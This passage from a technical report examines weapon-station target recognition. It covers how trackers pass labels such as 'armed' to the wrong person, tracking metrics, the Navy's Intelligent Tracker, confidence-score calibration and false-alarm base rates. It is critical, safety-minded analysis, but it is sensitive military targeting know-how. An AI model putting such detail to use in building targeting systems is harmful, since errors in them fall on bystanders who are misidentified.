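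How long the wrong label lasts depends on the software. If each new frame can replace the label, "armed" may disappear as soon as the detector gets a clear view of empty hands. If an operator added the label, it probably stays until somebody removes it. Some software averages class scores along the whole track, so a long run of frames showing the rifleman can outweigh the first few showing the passer-by. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of averaging in a search of runways for unexploded munitions.

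A narrower search window would not have helped here, because the passer-by stood closer to its centre than the rifleman did, and narrowing it would have excluded only the rifleman. Narrow windows also lose correct matches. Chou and colleagues set theirs to contain 95% of correct matches, so even a perfectly tuned filter would reject one in twenty of them. A more promising safeguard is to remove the label whenever two boxes fall inside one window, until the detector or the operator has checked again, although this takes some of the operator's time.

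Many trackers use more than distance to match boxes to tracks. They calculate a mismatch score for every pairing of a track with a box and choose the set of pairings with the lowest total. Chou and colleagues base this score on how far the box is from the predicted position, how much it overlaps the predicted box, and how closely its contents resemble earlier images of the object. Distance becomes unreliable when the camera jerks. Overlap is unreliable for small boxes because a shift of a few pixels removes it. Appearance becomes less reliable when something partly hides the object, because the box then contains some of whatever is in front.

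At night, appearance helps even less. Sun, Ko and colleagues describe pedestrians' silhouettes in thermal video as "nearly interchangeable" (*Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency*, 2026). A tracker using a thermal camera would have to distinguish the two people by the truck almost entirely by their positions.

### Starting, keeping and dropping a track

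Detectors produce many false boxes that last a single frame, so trackers usually wait for several matches before they confirm a track. Chou and colleagues require three in a row. This rule removes brief false boxes much better than lasting ones, because a branch that resembles a drone in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. If each frame were independent of the last, a patch of clutter that produced a false box in one frame out of ten would produce three in a row about once in a thousand tries, but repeated errors like the branch make this more likely.

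The rule also delays real tracks. An object that the detector finds in 80% of frames has only a 51% chance of being detected in all of the first three. Palladino and colleagues tried discarding short tracks and found that this slightly lowered both false alarms and the best detection rate, so they left the filter out.

In Chou and colleagues' tracker, a box with a confidence score of at least 0.60 can start a track. A box scoring between 0.30 and 0.60 can only continue a track that had a match in the previous frame, and the software ignores anything lower. This lets the tracker keep following someone who passes behind a bush. But the operator may also see a steady, labelled box around something the detector would not have reported if it had just come into view.

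When there is no match, the tracker continues on prediction alone and drops the track after a set number of misses. Chou and colleagues set this limit at 30 frames, and Sun and colleagues set it at 40. Sun and colleagues' video ran at 10 frames a second, so a track could last four seconds without a match. At 30 frames a second, the same 40 frames would last only 1.3 seconds, so a reviewer needs the limit in seconds.

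A short limit breaks tracks that could have continued. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a vehicle hidden for 50 frames got a new number when it reappeared, as the 30-frame rule requires. Four others kept their numbers after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and the roof of a toll station. A long limit gives the search window time to grow and include other objects.

Sun and colleagues give a new track the number of a lost one if it starts within 7 frames and 60 pixels of where the old track was lost. That is reasonable in a study of pedestrians at road junctions, where a track that starts so soon usually belongs to the same person. The rule would be dangerous on a weapon station, because if labels carried over with the numbers, the label "armed" could pass from a person who went behind a truck to someone else who stepped out within 0.7 seconds.

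For people, then, it seems better to drop tracks early, because an operator who loses a correct label has to look again, but keeping a wrong one may get somebody killed. The balance is different for a drone that will arrive in 17 seconds, particularly if no friendly aircraft are flying.

### What the tracking measures count

The most widely used measure is multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, give the formula:

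MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + number changes) / real objects

The last term counts every real object in every frame. A "number change" occurs when one real object's track number changes. Benchmarks call this an identity switch. This is easily confused with the error beside the truck, where a single track went from one person to another. Luiten and colleagues call that error an ID transfer, and MOTA doesn't count it.

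They illustrate this with a two-frame film. If one object appears in both frames and the tracker gives it two numbers, MOTA is 0.5. If a different object appears in each frame and the tracker joins them into one track, MOTA is a perfect 1.0. In the truck example, MOTA would count an error when the rifleman received a new number. If he had slipped away behind the truck, it would have counted no error, even though the passer-by's box was still marked "armed".

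Even the number changes that MOTA does count barely affect the score. Suppose ten people are in view for 1,000 frames, making 10,000 appearances, and the tracker has 300 misses, 200 false alarms and 4 number changes. MOTA is 1 − 504 / 10,000, or 94.96%. Without the number changes it would be 95%. Among the ten leading trackers on one benchmark in April 2020, Luiten and colleagues found on average about 99 misses and false alarms for every number change.

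Two other measures give identity more weight. IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole film. It counts a detection as correct only if it belongs to the paired track, then combines precision and recall. If a track follows the rifleman for 60 frames and the passer-by for 40, only the frames from one of them can count as correct.

Luiten and colleagues' own measure, HOTA, is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Association accuracy is the average score of the correct detections, where each one's score is the number of frames in which its track and its object coincide, divided by the number in which either appears. HOTA also includes association precision, which falls when one track covers several objects,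 so it is the figure most relevant to the passer-by's problem.

Association precision is still an average. A film might have eleven tracks of 1,000 frames each, ten of them perfect, while the eleventh follows a rifleman for 900 frames and then a passer-by for 100. The eleventh track's association precision is 0.82, but the whole film's is 0.98. At 30 frames a second, the passer-by has carried the rifleman's label for more than three seconds.

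A count of track number changes also leaves out how long each change lasts, as *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) points out. After one tracker in that study was modified, its number changes rose from 1,936 to 1,995, but its IDF1 and HOTA both improved. For a weapon station, the useful figures would be how often a label moved to a different person and how long it stayed there, and none of the usual measures gives either.

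### Recent results on thermal and aerial video

Sun and colleagues tested SORT, a simple tracker that uses a Kalman filter and box overlap, on thermal video of pedestrians at urban intersections. It scored 98.44% on MOTA but only 82.25% on IDF1, which means it found nearly everyone but was much less reliable at keeping their identities straight. A repair step that rejoined broken tracks raised IDF1 to 84.93%. This step ran after the recording had ended, when both halves of each broken track were available, so a gunner watching live could not have had the same benefit. The paper's abstract links these figures to the official benchmark, but they are identical to the paper's results on its own validation set of six clips.

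In tests on drone footage, number changes and MOTA are only loosely related. Chou and colleagues compared trackers on UAVDT, a collection of road traffic filmed from the air. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, DynUAV, filmed from a small drone as it turned, climbed and zoomed at heights of 80 to 120 metres. The table shows two trackers from each study.

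| Test | Tracker | MOTA | IDF1 | Number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVDT | SORT | 20.48% | 31.50% | 941 |
| UAVDT | ByteTrack | 20.82% | 36.58% | 139 |
| DynUAV | StrongSORT | 68.18% | 71.21% | 1,394 |
| DynUAV | TrackTrack | 66.95% | 74.81% | 256 |

On UAVDT, the two trackers' MOTA scores differ by a third of a percentage point, but one has nearly seven times as many number changes as the other. On DynUAV, a buyer ranking the eleven trackers by MOTA would have chosen StrongSORT, which had more than five times as many number changes as TrackTrack.

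Chou and colleagues' own tracker had the best MOTA on UAVDT, 21.56%, with 172 number changes. They acknowledge that they chose its settings using the test videos, so its small lead is weak evidence that it tracks better than the others. They also report a mean average precision of 0.99 for their detector, which is hard to reconcile with such a low MOTA unless the detector's test images were much easier than the tracking videos.

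Ye and colleagues also measured the effect of camera movement by switching off the step that corrects for it. Number changes rose from 583 to 1,123 for one tracker and from 256 to 439 for TrackTrack. The correction helped most in the videos where the camera moved most. This matters for a gun on a moving vehicle, although none of these tests used one. A camera on a truck roof sees people and vehicles from the side, so they probably hide one another more often than when seen from above.

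### The US Navy's Intelligent Tracker

One publicly documented tracker for guns, the Intelligent Tracker, comes from the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, a Navy laboratory in Virginia. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021) describes it as an addition to the fire control of the Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle. The tracker takes video from the cameras on the gun turret, uses a neural network to find objects in thermal and visible images, and builds tracks in real time to help the operator.

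The training images came from open-source datasets and from datasets that the Dahlgren team put together, none of which the article names. Public image collections tend to contain many ordinary cars and pedestrians and few military vehicles, so any military label probably depends heavily on the team's own images, which an outside reviewer can't examine. At the time, the team was also cutting parts out of the network and reducing its numerical precision so that it would run faster on a small Nvidia computer. Both changes can alter which objects a detector finds, so results from the full-size network would not show how well the smaller one performs.

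The article says that initial measurements "bode well" but gives no rate for misses, false alarms or identity switches, so readers can't judge how well the tracker works. The omission isn't surprising, since the article is a laboratory's account of its own product.

The caption to an official picture of the system, from NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees the laboratory, says that several "potential targets walk in an urban setting" while the software generates their tracks. It does not explain why it calls these pedestrians potential targets, and a tracker can follow anyone its detector finds. According to the caption, the tracks work with a fire control system to lock onto a specific threat, which eases the burden on the operator. The lock depends on the track staying with the same person, so an identity switch would move the lock to someone else.

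The laboratory's related Automated Remote Engagement System was demonstrated on an unmanned boat in 2018. Seapower's *Navy Selects Kongsberg to Help Develop Autonomous Target Recognition for Marine Corps* (2021) reports that in September 2021 the laboratory signed an agreement with Kongsberg, a Norwegian maker of remote weapon stations, to demonstrate a weapon system that identifies, recognises and engages targets autonomously. Tracking errors would matter more in such a system because fewer people would be watching the box that marks the target.

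### Signs of a broken track

Several signs are visible on the screen, and most of them also leave a trace in the log.

| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The box glides over a wall or a truck with nobody visible inside it | The tracker is predicting without detections, and its search window is growing |
| One box jumps or changes size between frames | The track has matched a different object |
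| All the boxes jump together | The mount moved, and some tracks may have matched wrongly as a result |
| Someone comes out of cover walking at a different speed or in a different direction | The track may have passed to another person |
| Two boxes meet and only one comes out | The remaining track could be on either person |
| A new track number starts close to where an old one ended | The tracker lost the object, and the software may have copied the old label across |
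| The label stays while the detector's own score for that class falls | The label comes from earlier frames, possibly of someone else |

Software can count some of these signs without hand-labelled footage. *TriNetra* (2026) does so for 14 short clips. A SORT-style tracker made 1.3 implausible jumps per 1,000 frames of track and created 1.92 tracks for each object in view. Another tracker, which used only motion, made 0.1 jumps and created 1.55 tracks.

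Low counts are only weak reassurance, however. When two people pass within a metre of each other, a track can switch from one to the other without a visible jump. A track that wrongly covers two people also reduces the number of tracks, so the error improves the tracks-per-object figure.

The best check is to compare the person now in the box with the person in the frame where the detector first labelled him "armed". A commander with a second screen could do this while the operator keeps watching, if the station allows video replay. After the event, an investigator can do it only if the log holds the video and the detector's raw boxes and scores for each frame. A log that holds only the finished tracks would show one armed man walking behind a truck and coming out on the other side, even if the tracker had switched to a different man.

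## Checking what a confidence score means

General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank, is developing software that alerts a crew to objects in the terrain and gives a confidence estimate for each. In The National Interest's *Will AI Targeting Make Tank Gunners Obsolete?*, Tim Reese, one of the company's business directors, gives the example "'that's a Russian T 72' with 80 percent confidence". He was illustrating an idea in an interview, so the figure isn't evidence about the product. But a gunner who saw it on a screen would need to know what the 80 percent refers to.

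The percentage might be the chance that the object is a T-72. It might only measure how high "T-72" scored relative to the other labels on the network's list, or it might combine that with the network's score for whether any object is there. It is very unlikely to be the chance that the tank is Russian, since Ukraine has T-72s too. Reese also gave a harder example, in which the software distinguishes a civilian carrying logs from a soldier with an anti-tank missile, but he gave no percentage for it.

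A confidence score would be most useful to a gunner if it matched how often the label is right, so that labels shown at 80% were correct eight times in ten. Testers can check this by counting correct labels, and for many detectors the scores don't match the counts.

### How raw outputs become scores

For each box, the last layer of the network produces one number per class. These raw outputs can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into scores that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the raw outputs for a box are 3.0 for "T-72", 1.2 for "truck" and 0.5 for "pickup":

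e^3.0 = 20.09, e^1.2 = 3.32, e^0.5 = 1.65, total 25.06

T-72: 20.09 / 25.06 = 0.80

The truck gets 0.13 and the pickup 0.07. Other detectors use a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts each raw output z separately. The same three raw outputs would then become 0.95, 0.77 and 0.62, which don't add up to 1. (A network trained with a sigmoid would produce different raw outputs, so neither formula inherently gives higher scores.) In both cases the score lies between 0 and 1 because of the formula, not because anyone has counted how often the detector is right.

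Training doesn't supply the missing count. The usual penalty for a training image is −ln(score of the correct class), which is 0.22 for a correct "T-72" at 0.80. If training doubles all three raw outputs, the label stays the same, but the score rises to 0.97 and the penalty falls to 0.03. On new images, doubling the outputs would be risky because a wrong label with a very high score carries a heavy penalty, and scores that matched the real success rate would give the lowest average penalty. But training repeats the same images many times, until the network labels nearly all of them correctly, so the score that matches the success rate on those images is close to 1.

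Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives this as part of the reason neural networks are more overconfident than earlier classifiers, despite being more accurate. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more accurate system gives confidence scores that better match how often it is right.

### Calibration on 1,000 detections

A detector is calibrated if its scores agree with its results, so that of detections scored 0.9, nine in ten are right. To measure how far it falls short, testers sort detections into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. Here is a hypothetical test with 1,000 detections:

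| Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error is 0.050 + 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.105, so the scores are off by about ten percentage points on average. The scores are higher than the accuracy in every row, so this detector is overconfident. The top row probably matters most for a weapon, because people are most likely to act on those boxes. Its mean score of 0.95 implies 25 wrong labels among 500, but there were 75.

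A low error doesn't prove that the scores are useful. Of the 1,000 detections, 705 were correct, so software that gave every box a score of 0.705 would have an error of zero on this test, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish correct boxes from wrong ones. An average can also hide scores that are too low in some conditions and too high in others. If a bin with a mean score of 0.75 was right 90% of the time by day and 60% by night, with equal numbers of each, its gap would be zero.

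Small bins are unreliable too. With 500 detections, a share correct of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gap of 0.10 is very unlikely to be chance. With 20 detections, the standard error is 0.08, and the same gap could easily be chance. The calculation also assumes that the detections are independent, so 500 frames of one truck can't be counted as 500 detections.

### Why detectors need their own measure

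The measure above was designed for software that labels whole images, where every image gets a score. A detector gives no score to an object it misses, so the eight drones that had no box in the afternoon of test footage at the start of this report would not count towards the calibration error. A detector could be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the drones. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that recalibration can't help, because the detector never produces a probability that a region is empty. The gunner's screen therefore can't show one.

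Checking a detector's scores is also complicated by the need to judge how well each box is positioned. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual adaptation, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares each bin's mean score with its precision. A box that passes the overlap cut-off counts as fully correct, however loosely it fits. The stricter localisation-aware error compares the mean score with precision multiplied by the average overlap (IoU) of the correct boxes. If a bin has a mean score of 0.80, a precision of 0.80 and an average IoU of 0.70, there is no gap under D-ECE. The stricter measure compares 0.80 with 0.56 (0.80 × 0.70), giving a gap of 0.24.

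Kuzucu and colleagues go further and want the score to equal the IoU, with no cut-off. In their example, the detected boxes for two cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores would be 1 and 0 under D-ECE with a cut-off of 0.5, but 0.74 and 0.48 under their measure. Their approach is sensible for a car that must steer around objects. But two products could both be "calibrated" while a score of 0.8 refers to the chance of a correct detection in one and the fit of the box in the other. A gunner reading 80% would almost certainly take it as the chance of a correct detection.

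Labelling and positioning errors are related risks because the same conditions cause both. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists occlusion, distance and poor image quality as conditions that make both tasks harder at the same time.

The result also depends on which boxes testers include. In Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison of five detectors, the one with the worst D-ECE on boxes scoring at least 0.3 had the best on those scoring above 0.7. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that large numbers of low-scoring boxes can distort the localisation-aware error. They can also distort the simpler error. Adding 9,000 boxes that score 0.02, 1% of them correct, to the 1,000 in the table would reduce the calibration error from 0.105 to about 0.02, even though the operator would not see the new boxes and those on the screen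 would be as overconfident as before. Removing duplicate boxes changes calibration too, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022). It makes sense to measure calibration on the boxes that reach the operator.

Measuring small boxes separately also helps. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) does this by grouping detections according to position and size as well as score.

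Boxes around small objects fail the overlap test most easily, which can also distort the scores. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied thermal images of people taken from drones, in which the median person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. It used a training method that lowers the score of any box with too little overlap. The localisation-aware error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 in low-contrast images, and also rose in medium- and high-contrast images. The method had trained the detector to give lower scores to boxes that were on the person.

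They propose judging boxes by a distance measure that doesn't get stricter as the object shrinks. Leaving out cases where another person was a possible match, 83.8% of the boxes that failed the overlap test were correct by that measure. But a second person close by is the case that worries a gunner, so the looser rule is better suited to a search for lost hikers than to a weapon.

### Scores and position errors in 955 drone detections

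Karlson and colleagues, whose gun turret simulation was the source of some of the earlier figures on average precision, also tested whether a detector's score indicates how well it has placed the box. For each of 955 drone detections from one detector, they compared the score with the position error, which is the distance between the centres of the detector's box and the human-drawn box.

The correlation between the confidence score and the error was −0.29, where −1 would mean that the error falls in a perfectly straight line as the score rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line accounts for about 8% of the variation in the error. Among the 712 detections that scored 0.99 or more, the correlation was −0.07, so a straight line accounts for less than half a percent of the variation.

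Karlson and colleagues then took detections of drones of similar apparent size and grouped them by IoU. Mean scores rose steadily with the fit of the box:

| IoU of the group | Detections | Mean score | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 95 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 127 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 248 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.9 | 224 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

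(The groups add up to 744, though the paper's text gives 747.)

Both results can be true. A group average cancels out the scatter of individual boxes. Among detections scoring 0.8 or more, the position error ranged from almost nothing to about six metres at the assumed distance. The groups also span scores from 0.32 to 1.00, while the 712 top detections span only a hundredth of the scale, which leaves little variation in score for any error to correlate with. Unlike position error, IoU also reflects whether the box is the right size. Its correlation with the score was 0.61 across all 955 detections.

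The grouping gives the average score of well-fitting boxes. The reverse would be more useful to an operator, who sees the score and wants to know how well the box fits.

Karlson and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to a shortage of low scores, since 79% of the detections scored 0.8 or more. That is statistically plausible, but an operator's screen has the same shortage because the threshold hides low-scoring boxes. In practice, the difference between 0.99 and 1.00 would therefore give the operator almost no information about position. They still conclude that the score may predict accuracy, which seems fair for sorting large batches of detections but too generous for judging a single box.

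The simulation treated every drone as stationary and 1,000 metres away, although some of the images showed one within about a metre of the camera. It therefore didn't test the effects of motion, although a moving drone blurs and its box can lag behind it. The study used only one detector, and another might produce quite different scores. Only about three boxes (0.3%) lay completely off a drone, and those scored below 0.4. With so few false alarms, the study can't show whether a gull would also score 0.99.

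### Rescaling the scores

The easiest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the constant that minimises the penalty on a set of labelled images kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the raw outputs for the T-72 become 1.5, 0.6 and 0.25, and its score drops from 0.80 to 0.59. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so the model makes the same mistakes with lower scores.

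Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with roughly the success rate of boxes that had similar scores, without moving a lower score above a higher one. Kuzucu and colleagues got excellent results with it, as long as the images used for the repair resembled the test images. The table gives D-ECE in percentage points for one detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

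| Repair | D-ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8 |
| Isotonic regression, using other COCO images | 1.3 |
| Isotonic regression, using images from a different collection | 14.2 |

Adjusting the confidence scores with the wrong images was worse than not adjusting them. Average precision was 44.1 in all three cases, so a buyer who checked only that figure would have seen no difference.

Flexible repairs also need a lot of data. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared repairs on a collection of only 3,671 military radar images of vehicles. Temperature scaling worked best throughout, while isotonic regression helped little or did harm. These results don't really conflict with those of Kuzucu and colleagues, because temperature scaling estimates only one number, and a small military collection may not support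 much more than that.

The need for matching images is a serious problem for a weapon. Domain shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it processes in use, is normal in war, and nobody has labelled images from a future battlefield. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that calibration often breaks under domain shift, leaving scores too high or too low. The error varies by class, object size and region of the image, so a single temperature can't correct it. Even if the images themselves don't change, tank scores fitted where half the vehicles were tanks will be too high where tanks are rare.

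Better-calibrated confidence scores don't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### When human labellers disagree

All these repairs compare scores with labels that people supplied. If five people label a distant vehicle, three may say "tank" and two "truck". The usual practice is to record the majority label, "tank", as if all five had agreed.

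Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how majority-vote labels affect temperature scaling. They used small, blurry pictures, each labelled by about 51 people, and measured error against the full spread of those labels. One model's uncorrected scores were off by 4.97 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 4.29 points when fitted to the majority labels and to 1.51 when fitted to the full spread. The fitted temperatures were 2.03 and 3.18 respectively, so the majority labels had left the model too confident.

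In an artificial example, temperature scaling, the usual fix for confidence scores, made them less accurate. One group of data points belonged to one class 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, but a vote always chose the more common class. A tester who had only the voted labels would have seen temperature scaling cut the error from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the error against the real mixture rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

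On the same pictures, the remedy worked about as well with one person's label, picked at random for each image (1.53), as with all 51. Anyone commissioning labels for distant vehicles should therefore keep the individual answers.

This carries over only partly to weapons, because Tao and colleagues measure agreement with people, who may all be wrong. Whether a vehicle at 3 kilometres is a tank doesn't depend on what the labellers think, and a record of what was parked on the test range is better evidence than any number of opinions. Where there is no such record, the spread of opinions at least indicates how little the picture shows.

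### Noise in the image and ignorance in the model

When good labellers disagree about a picture because it is blurry, researchers call the uncertainty aleatoric. A longer lens or a closer look would reduce it, but more training wouldn't. Uncertainty is epistemic when the image is sharp but the model has never learned about the object in it. If the object is an unfamiliar combine harvester, the remedy is training images of combine harvesters rather than more pixels.

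The score doesn't separate them, and it can be badly misleading in cases of ignorance. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs. Suppose an ambulance, which is not on the class list, produces raw outputs of −4 for "T-72", −7 for "truck" and −8 for "pickup". All three are strongly negative, so the object fits none of the classes well. Softmax still gives the T-72 a score of 0.94, because −4 is much higher than the other two outputs and the scores have to add up to 1.

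A sigmoid would give the T-72 class a much better score of 0.02 here. It can still give a high score to an unfamiliar object that shares features with a listed one. An excavator has tracks and a long arm, so a network that learned to recognise tanks by their tracks and gun barrels could give an excavator a higher raw output than a real tank half-hidden by trees. Some detectors add a "background" class for everything else, which has the same limits as an "unknown" label.

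Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, conclude that trained detectors typically don't reliably assess uncertainty about their own knowledge. The Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) acknowledges that it isn't always clear why a system classifies something as a tank or a civilian, or how confident the system is. It describes research on managing that uncertainty, with aided target recognition as one use, but gives no calibration figures.

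Older methods for combining detectors had a related weakness. *Dynamic Belief Fusion for Object Detection* (2015) argues that ordinary Bayesian fusion cannot express ignorance, and its method reserves part of the total belief for "uncertain" alongside "target" and "non-target". A display that worked this way could show whether the evidence was evenly split between tank and truck or missing altogether.

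### Ensembles, sets of labels and abstaining

An ensemble runs several separately trained models on the same image. If they disagree, at least some of them are unreliable on that image, which a single model's score may not show. Suppose two of five models draw a box with a score of 0.9 and the other three draw none. Averaging the two scores gives 0.9, while dividing their sum by five gives 0.36. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) divides by the total number of models so that a box drawn by only a few of them can't get a high score.

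But models trained on the same images tend to share mistakes. In the Army collection where the D20 gun always stands beside the MT-LB, five models could all learn to report a gun that isn't there. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the calibration of ensembles became much worse under domain shift. Five models also need about five times the computing, and engineers of at least one naval gun tracker were already removing parts of a single network to make it fast enough.

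Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set, such as "tank or truck", and promises that the set will contain the right label a chosen share of the time. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to detectors, where it can also widen boxes by a safety margin and choose the score below which the software ignores a box. For the labels alone, it works roughly as follows. Engineers take n labelled images that the model hasn't trained on and make the sets just large enough that

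(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted error rate

where a failure is an image whose true label falls outside its set. With 99 images and a permitted rate of 10%, there can be at most nine failures. The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the next image. A promise of 1% needs at least 99 images, and a promise of 0.1% needs at least 999.

This guarantee holds even if the original scores aren't calibrated. It is also far better to show a gunner "tank or ambulance" than "tank, 0.8". But the guarantee covers only an average over all images. If ambulances made up a tenth of the images, the sets could contain the right label for 99% of the other vehicles and only 9% of the ambulances, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The calibration images must also be drawn independently from the same conditions as the images in use, so the guarantee doesn't hold under domain shift, and 999 frames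 from one video don't count as 999 independent images. No set can contain the right label for an object that isn't on the class list.

The software can also abstain and leave a doubtful object to a human. In the table of 1,000 detections, withholding every label below the top bin would reduce the share of wrong labels from 29.5% to 15%, but it would also withhold 280 correct ones. Abstaining catches only the errors that come with low scores. Penso describes the same problem in medicine, where physicians review images with low-confidence results and the disasters come from confident mistakes that nobody reviews. An unfamiliar vehicle labelled with a score of 0.94 would not be sent to a human. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticise existing tests of how detectors handle such unfamiliar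 inputs, so a maker's claim that its software can recognise them needs separate evidence.

If the software removes the box along with the label when it abstains, the operator may conclude that nothing is there. Keeping the box and marking it "unknown" would be safer.

### Adding up scores over several frames

A tracker collects many scores for the same object, and it is tempting to combine them into one impressive number. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.8 for "tank" in each of five frames. If tanks and other vehicles are equally likely to begin with, and each frame is independent evidence, the odds multiply:

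odds from one frame = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

odds from five frames = 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

probability = 1,024 / 1,025 = 0.999

The multiplication is correct, but video frames are hardly ever independent. At 30 frames a second, five frames last a sixth of a second, and the vehicle, the light and the angle barely change in that time. Five near-identical frames provide little more evidence than one, so they justify a probability of only about 0.8.

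Most real cases lie between fully independent views and near-identical frames. If the vehicle turns enough during the five frames to give the equivalent of two independent views, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. That assumes the single scores were calibrated. If boxes scored 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, even five independent views give a probability of only 0.88, and five near-identical frames give 0.6.

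Some software avoids this inflation by averaging the scores along a track, since the average of five scores of 0.8 is still 0.8. But if a wrong label gets high scores throughout the track, its average will also be high. An operator who wants better evidence needs a different view, such as the other side of the vehicle or the thermal image, although distance or smoke may spoil both views.

*Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020), a study of laser scans for driverless cars, notes that adjacent frames make the combined score overconfident. Its system therefore counts a new frame only if the object looks sufficiently different from before, with a cut-off that the user sets. That is a good rule, but the system also fixes the score once it is high enough and then follows the object without classifying it again. This saves computation on a road,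 but on a weapon station an identity switch would go uncorrected because the software would never classify the new person.

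## Setting a threshold and counting the false alarms

Even when confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, someone has to choose the threshold at which a box appears on the operator's screen. Lowering the threshold shows more real targets but also more false alarms, such as gulls, branches and farmers, while raising it removes many false alarms but also hides some real targets. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed targets, because some non-targets score higher than some real targets. Reducing both requires a better detector or a better image.

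### Reading the curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms at every threshold. It plots the share of real targets that the software flags (the hit rate, or recall) against the share of other objects that it flags (the false-alarm rate). *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the curve to the Second World War, when analysts used it to measure how well radar equipment distinguished enemy planes from random interference.

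Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work through an example of a medical test that carries over easily to vehicles. The scores of harmless cases are normally distributed around 0, and the scores of the cases the test is meant to detect are normally distributed around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Unlike confidence scores, these scores can take any value. Three thresholds give three points on the curve.

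| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Other objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31% | 69% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 99% | 1% | 69% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the software flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.0 raises the hit rate by 53 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 15, which looks worthwhile. Lowering it again to −0.5 raises the hit rate by only 15 points and the false alarm rate by 53. Software that guessed at random would stay on the straight diagonal between the two corners.

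Makers often quote the area under the curve, which is 0.92 here. Under certain assumptions, this area is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. It covers many thresholds that nobody would use, and it doesn't depend on how rare the targets are.

The false-alarm rate, the horizontal axis of a ROC curve, is also hard to define for a detector, because nobody can count the patches of sky where it correctly reported nothing. Testers have still traditionally used ROC curves to judge target recognition, as Karlson and colleagues note, so a reader has to check what the false-alarm rate is measured against, such as objects, frames or hours of video. The next example counts people or vehicles, and assumes that the software has already found each one and only has to decide whether to flag it.

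### 10,000 observed, 100 of them hostile

Suppose a station watches 10,000 people or vehicles, of which 1% are hostile. The software flags 95% of the hostile ones and 5% of the others. (This generously supposes that a picture can settle who is hostile.)

hostile: 1% × 10,000 = 100

correct alerts: 95% × 100 = 95

false alerts: 5% × 9,900 = 495

share of alerts that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16

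About five alerts in six concern somebody harmless, even though the system detects 95% of hostile people and raises false alarms on only 5% of harmless ones. The harmless group is 99 times as large, so 5% of it produces far more alerts than 95% of the hostile group. Statisticians call it the base-rate fallacy to conclude from these rates that an alert is 95% likely to be right.

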